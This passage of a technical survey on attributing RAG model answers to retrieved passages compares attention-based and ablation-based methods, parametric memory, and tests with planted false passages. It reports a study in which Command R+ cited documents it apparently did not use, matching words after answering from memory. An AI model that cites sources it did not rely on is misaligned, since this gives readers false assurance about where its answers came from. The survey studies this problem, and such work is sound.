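A score for each pair of passages would capture the interaction, but a long page has thousands of pairs of sentences, and larger groups add more. *SPEX* (2025) keeps the number manageable by assuming that few interactions matter, much as ContextCite assumes that few sentences do. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of this kind. On long inputs, its scores reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately, and on HotpotQA the interactions it found matched human annotations.

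Attention scores may be low for one of two passages that an answer needs. In the Wilson example, the sentence about King Crimson refers to him only as "He". Just before the model writes "Steven", a copying head could attend to his name in the passage about the album. If the model had already connected the two passages while reading the prompt, the King Crimson sentence might get little attention at that step, even though removing it would make the answer less probable.

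Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, propose a score for each document. They have the model answer several times with only that document, measure how much the answers vary in meaning, and subtract this from the variation with all documents present. They replaced one of five documents with a false one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The false document had the highest score in 86% of cases.

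The variation in answers when all documents are present is the same whichever document is being scored, so the ranking depends only on how consistent the answers are with each document alone. The score doesn't measure whether those answers match the original answer. An irrelevant document could rank high if the model answers confidently from memory, and two documents that the answer requires together could both rank low. The test had only one false document per question, so it couldn't detect low rankings for documents that are needed together.

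### Searching through groups of passages

TracLLM is an ablation method for long contexts in which several passages may matter. To find five passages among 200, for example, it first divides the 200 into eight groups and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves, then repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. This takes about six rounds.

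In one version of the method, the group scores are Shapley values that average only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. Wang and colleagues observe that a passage may add a lot in some orders and nothing in others, so averaging all the gains understates its importance. In the table, A's gain is either 0 or 5 when the passages repeat a fact or the answer needs both, so this change raises its score from 2.5 to 5. That makes A easier to find, but the scores of A and B then add up to twice the total effect.

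Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds every relevant passage, as long as one looks for enough passages, when any one of the relevant passages is enough for the answer or when all of them are necessary. Many answers fit neither case. Suppose an answer needs both Wilson's work with King Crimson, which two passages mention, and the album's date, which only one passage gives. Leave-one-out scores the passage with the date at 5 and the others at 0, so the answer seems to rest on one passage. The Shapley values are about 3.3 for the passage with the date and 0.8 for each of the others.

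### Attention when passages compete

*AttnTrace* argues that attention spreads thin when several passages could each produce the same answer. Suppose m tokens in these passages have similar keys in some attention head. *AttnTrace* proves that the largest weight on any of them is at most

1 / (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d)))

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query vector, d is its number of entries, and λ measures how much the keys differ. If the keys are identical, λ is 0 and no token can have a weight above 1/m. If they differ a lot, the limit is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing. The researchers also planted up to ten passages that supported the same answer, while keeping the context length fixed. The average maximum weight fell as they planted more passages.

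This spreading doesn't change the order of passages within one head, because removing a passage raises all the remaining weights by the same factor, but it can change the order when weights are averaged over heads. Suppose one head gives five copies 0.18 each, while another gives an irrelevant passage 0.3 and the copies nothing. The averages are 0.09 for each copy and 0.15 for the irrelevant passage, which ranks first. With only one copy in the prompt, its weight in the first head rises to 0.64 and its average to 0.32, so the copy ranks first.

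*AttnTrace* changes averaged attention in two ways. It averages over only the five tokens that receive the most attention in each passage, because weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest are noisy. It also draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, computes the attention scores in each, and averages them. A subset often leaves out some of the passages that repeat the same information, so attention is split among fewer copies.

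Using these subsets makes the method more like ablation, since a passage's score now depends on what happens when other passages are missing. The attention weights also no longer come from the run that produced the answer.

The table adds other methods to the earlier HotpotQA test with planted passages, in which each prompt had 50 retrieved passages. Each question had five planted passages and each method picked five, so precision (the share of picks that were planted) equals recall (the share of planted passages found).

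| Method | Precision and recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| Averaged attention | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 |

AttnTrace was more accurate and much faster than TracLLM, taking about 10 seconds compared with more than 100. But accuracy was measured by whether each method identified the passages the experimenters had planted, so the result doesn't show that AttnTrace predicts ablation effects better.

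The test also provides little evidence about answers that need several passages together, although HotpotQA questions normally require two. Each planted passage could generally produce the wrong answer by itself, so this was a test of repeated facts. That explains why leave-one-out did so badly, and why scoring each passage alone, which took about two seconds, did nearly as well as TracLLM.

A separate experiment used two planted passages that worked only together. In the version with retrieved passages, AttnTrace found 99% of them and TracLLM found 91%. With long documents, both found 98%. *AttnTrace* explains that each output token combines information from all the earlier tokens, so attention can reflect joint influence without testing combinations. These results are encouraging, but ordinary evidence like the sentence about King Crimson is a harder test. In the version with retrieved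 passages, both planted texts repeated the user's question, which may have made them easy to find.

### Statements that follow from earlier statements

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context mentions his year of birth but not his age. ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the right passage but might find no source for the second.

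An ablation effect for the answer's second sentence is calculated with the first sentence still in place. If the passage with the year is removed, the model can still work out the age from the "1990" in its own first sentence, so the passage's effect is near zero. Attention scores can fail for a similar reason, because a head may get the year from the first sentence, and a score that counts only attention to passages leaves this weight out. The two scores may then agree closely even though neither shows where the year came from.

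Scoring both sentences together would reveal the passage's influence, because removing it makes "1990" less probable. Another option is to remove the passage and have the model regenerate the whole response. If the model then gave a different birth year, the age would change too. Regenerating the response measures the passage's total effect on the age, whereas the usual ablation effect measures only what the passage adds once the first sentence is fixed.

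Another approach follows the chain backward. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up attribution along direct and indirect paths, including paths through tokens the model has generated. Suppose "34" has an attribution of 0.05 to the passage and 0.6 to "1990" in the answer, and "1990" has an attribution of 0.8 to the passage. The indirect path contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, for a total of 0.53. Attention rollout multiplies weights in a similar way, but across the model's layers instead of steps in the answer.

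*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the idea to conversations in which an assistant also uses software tools. The method finds the three earlier messages with the highest scores for a statement. If the assistant wrote one of those messages, it repeats the search for that message until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. In one conversation, an airline assistant stated that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single search pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The repeated search led back to the health reason the customer had given.

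Across four models, a single search found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, while repeated searches found between 82% and 94%. Repeating the search helped with every scoring method tested, including averaged attention, AT2 and ContextCite, so a single search misses sources whether the scores come from attention or ablation. Language models annotated the correct chains based on where the information appeared, with some human checks. Some of the conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose attention weights aren't public, so the researchers used another model's attention. The results therefore show that repeated searches can find where information entered a conversation, but they are weaker evidence of what influenced the model that wrote it.

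## Answers the model already knew

Tracing an answer to a passage assumes that the answer came from the prompt, but some facts come from training. Suppose the model learned in training that the Marlow Street library reopened in 2013, and only passage 2 contains the year this time. The model gives "2013" a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.85 without it, so the leave-one-out effect is about 0.06. The effect is small because the model's parametric memory works like a duplicate passage that ablation can't delete. For a model that had never seen the date, deleting the passage might lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.05, an effect of 2.9. Both models could attend to the passage equally strongly.

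Models can often answer correctly without the documents. In the *AttnComp* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24% of Natural Questions correctly without any documents and 54% with 100 documents. For PopQA, another set of factual questions, the figures were 31% and 65%. If adding documents rarely made a correct answer wrong, the model could have given over 40% of its correct answers with documents from memory alone.

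### Why attention can't report "no source"

Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that context attribution should not attribute a statement to any part of the context when the statement comes from the model's training. Leave-one-out effects can meet this requirement because they can all be close to zero, but attention weights can't, because each head's weights must add up to 1 and some passage always has the highest attention score.

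However, a head can put its surplus weight on the first token of the prompt instead of on a passage. In the *AttnComp* measurements described earlier, the weight on this token rose substantially only when the documents were random, and changed little even when a search had ranked them 81st to 100th.

A high weight on the first token may therefore mean that the search failed completely. It probably doesn't show that the model knew the answer, since a passage that states the answer is highly relevant even if the model already knows it. The researchers also measured attention from the question's tokens, before the model had written anything, and did not separate the questions the model could answer unaided from the rest.

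*AttnComp* also reports that some documents get a lot of attention even when none are relevant. To fix this, the researchers trained an attention layer to put its weight on an instruction at the start of the prompt in such cases. On HotpotQA, the average overlap between the model's answer and the correct one was 0.13 (out of 1) when the instruction took more than 90% of the weight, and 0.91 when it took less than 10%. After this training, attention can indicate that no document is relevant, but it still can't indicate that the model could have answered without a relevant document.

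### A threshold or a run without passages

One remedy is to report a source only if its score exceeds a threshold. An attention threshold removes passages that get a little stray weight, but passage 2 would pass any reasonable one. A threshold works better for ablation effects because an effect of zero means that removing the passage doesn't change the answer's probability. If a source has to change that probability by at least a factor of two, the threshold is 0.69, and passage 2's effect is only 0.06.

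A no-context baseline uses one extra run to score the same answer with every passage removed. If the answer's probability stays high, the model either learned the answer in training or can predict it from the question. The baseline also helps distinguish a memorized answer from one that several passages repeat, because it removes every copy of the fact at once.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a method called MIRAGE around such a baseline. It has two steps:

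1. For each token of the answer, compare the model's distribution over next tokens with and without the retrieved documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Keep only the tokens for which the divergence exceeds a threshold.
2. For each token kept, find the context tokens that most affect its probability relative to the token the model would have preferred without the documents. Cite the documents that contain them.

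If we treat all tokens other than "2013" as a single token, the divergence for the year is about 0.01 in the model that knows the date and 2.4 in the one that doesn't. With a suitable threshold, MIRAGE would cite passage 2 only for the second model.

With a relative threshold, though, the method can't reliably report "no source". In one version, Qi and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the answer's mean divergence. Suppose the documents barely affect any of an answer's five tokens, with divergences of 0.01 for the year and 0.001 for each of the others. The threshold is then about 0.006, and the year still exceeds it. The other version uses a fixed threshold, which Qi and colleagues chose using 142 human-labeled examples.

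The test of MIRAGE used 1,144 examples in five languages, with answers from a small multilingual model. With the better of two settings for step 2, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time using the fixed threshold and 83.4% using the relative one. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, which judged whether each document supported the answer, reached 84.2% with machine translation. The annotators also judged support, so these results don't show how well step 1 detects answers from memory.

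MIRAGE uses gradients in step 2, but attention could replace them. The baseline would be used to determine whether an answer token depends on the documents at all, and attention would then be used to rank the documents.

### Use and necessity

The attention score for passage 2 may still be accurate, because the model may have used the passage to get the year even though it could have answered without it.

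This could happen if, for example, the logit of "2013" is −3 without the passage or the memory, and each of them adds 5.

| What the model has | Logit | Probability of "2013" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| Passage only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Memory only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 7 | 0.999 |

Deleting the passage lowers the log-probability by 2.9 if the model has no memory of the date, but by only 0.13 if it does, even though the passage adds 5 to the logit in both cases. The second effect is small because a probability can't rise above 1, so when memory and the passage both strongly support the answer, removing either one has little effect on the log-probability. A surrogate fitted to logits, like ContextCite's, could in principle give the passage the same weight in both models.

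Memory might also work as a backup that adds to the logit only when the passage is missing. The logit would then be 2 with or without the passage, so deleting the passage would show no effect on any scale, even though the model had taken the year from it. A third model might attend to the passage but rely entirely on memory, and its logit wouldn't change either. Only the third model's attention score would be misleading about whether it used the passage, but deleting the passage can't distinguish that model from the one with the backup.

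### Blocking attention to the passage or the question

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, studied how known facts reach the answer. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Eavan Boland was born in", with and without a retrieved context. GPT-4 wrote the context as five short segments, only one of which contained the answer ("Dublin"). The researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to either the subject in the question ("Eavan Boland") or the answer in the context, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

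| Blocked attention | Context | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the subject | No | 95% | about 60% |
| To the subject | Yes | under 5% | under 5% |
| To the answer in the context | Yes | up to 20% | up to 25% |

Without context, the models needed the subject to recall the fact. With context, blocking the subject had little effect, and blocking the answer in the context had a larger one. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the context and very little on memory.

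The experiment suggests that models read the answer from the context even when they already know it. But the small effect of blocking the subject doesn't show that memory was unused, just as a small effect of deleting a passage doesn't show that the passage was unused. Either source could make up for the loss of the other. Most of the answer's probability remained when the researchers blocked attention to the answer in the context. The models may have used memory instead, or other tokens may already have held the information. Blocking both the subject and the answer at once would help show how far memory and context made up for each other.

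The researchers also corrupted the subject and the context with noise, then restored the feed-forward output at the subject's last token to measure how much of the answer's probability returned. In 50 examples with Llama 2, this recovered 0.0375 of the probability, compared with 0.2 when there was no context and only the subject was corrupted. This is better evidence that context weakens recall, since the model no longer had the intact context to supply the answer. However, the corrupted context could itself have interfered, and the prompt included an instruction to use the context "and not prior knowledge". The model might rely more on memory with an ordinary RAG prompt that lacks this instruction.

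*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short follow-up by the same group, reports the falls of 20% and 25% as the effect of blocking the subject without context. This conflicts with the 95% and 60% in the earlier paper. In both papers, blocking the subject causes a fall of less than 5% when the context is present, but how much the effect differs with and without context is uncertain.

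### Attending to a passage and contradicting it

Attention can also be high on text that the answer conflicts with. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers in which Llama 2 7B contradicted accurate retrieved text or added claims that the text didn't support. They identified the span of text that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty part. GPT-4o judged that this span revealed the conflict in 77.5% of cases.

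In most of these cases, the model attended to the relevant text but did not follow it. Attribution based on attention scores would list the passage as a source, which a reader might take as a sign that the answer was sound. The study doesn't report how often a random span would have passed the same test, so 77.5% is hard to interpret precisely.

Sun and colleagues suspect two causes. Later parts of the model may lose the information that the copying heads retrieve, and late feed-forward blocks, which store much of a model's knowledge, may add too much of it. To test this, they replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random weights, and separately multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to nearby heads or blocks did. Because a tenfold increase is drastic, the second test shows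 that these blocks can override the context, but not how often they do so at normal strength.

The researchers also found that the model's copying heads scored higher on the use of context for correct answers it could give without any documents than for the faulty answers. This is weak evidence that knowing a fact doesn't stop a model from reading it in the passage. The score measures how closely the written token resembles the text a head attends to, and a correct date recalled from memory also resembles the date in the passage. It would be better to compare these answers with correct ones that the model could not have given without the documents.

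### Passages that disagree with memory

Changing the year in passage 2 is more informative than deleting the passage. If the passage gives 2015 instead of 2013 and the model writes "2015", the model must have used the passage, even if deleting it would barely have lowered the probability of "2013". Abbas and colleagues' test with false values relies on this.

A model follows the altered passage less often when its own knowledge of the fact is stronger. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on cases where the context and the model's own knowledge competed directly. A Llama model followed the context 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% of the time for those it was most certain of. In all five models, the odds of following the context were lower for more popular subjects.

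Even for the facts it knew best, the Llama model followed the context more than half the time. Deleting a passage that agrees with such a fact might have almost no effect, although changing the passage would often change the answer. For these facts, a strong attention score would be a better guide than a leave-one-out effect to whether a false passage could mislead the model. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a consistent result. Intervening on a model's internal state could make the model either copy from the context or recall from memory, and copying was easier to induce.

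Altering the passage can show that the model relied on it, but it can't rule out reliance. A model that still writes "2013" may have rejected the altered passage because it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. It might still have relied on the original passage, which matched what it had learned. Some models may also give neither year. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) counts such answers separately as it blocks attention to the retrieved evidence, which is sometimes an image, in more and more layers.

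*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work showing that attention heads can switch between promoting the context and promoting the model's memory when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. A fixed list of "memory heads" would therefore be an unreliable way to identify answers that came from memory. AT2's fixed coefficients might also be unreliable if its training examples contained few such conflicts.

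### Citations that match words

Models that write their own citations can cite a document for a fact they learned in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study with the Berlin example, tested this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite its sources. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to a document that didn't make the claim, and had the model answer again. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a text about a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited that text along with two genuine sources.

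When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of these planted documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues take such citations as a sign that the model answered from memory and then looked for matching words. Their test is stronger evidence for the matching than for the use of memory, because the model could have read the name in one of the genuine documents and cited the altered one as well. When they gave the model only the altered document, it produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% for the documents it had cited originally. A run with no documents would have shown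 more directly how often the model could answer from memory alone.

### Checking an answer

Wallat and colleagues argue that a statement from memory should have no citation or cite "model memory" as its source. On this view, listing passage 2 because it received attention gives the reader false assurance. The model would have written "2013" whatever the search returned, so the answer is only as reliable as the model's training, which the reader can't inspect. If the town later corrects the date on its website, the model may keep giving the old one.

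But someone checking whether the library reopened in 2013 needs a document that says so, and the attention score identifies one. A method that reported only passages with large ablation effects would often leave well-known facts without a source. Omitting a passage from the sources would also be inaccurate if the model did read it. If the passage and the model's memory share the same error, the attention score helps locate the faulty passage, and the small ablation effect indicates that deleting it won't correct the answer.

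The two views are compatible if the system reports use and necessity separately. It could list the passages with the highest attention scores, along with the answer's probability without any passages, which takes one extra run. For the library, it would report passage 2 and a probability of 0.85. The reader could then check the date in the passage and would also know that the model would probably have given the same answer without it. If the answer matters enough to justify another run, changing the year in the passage would test whether the model's answer changes with it.
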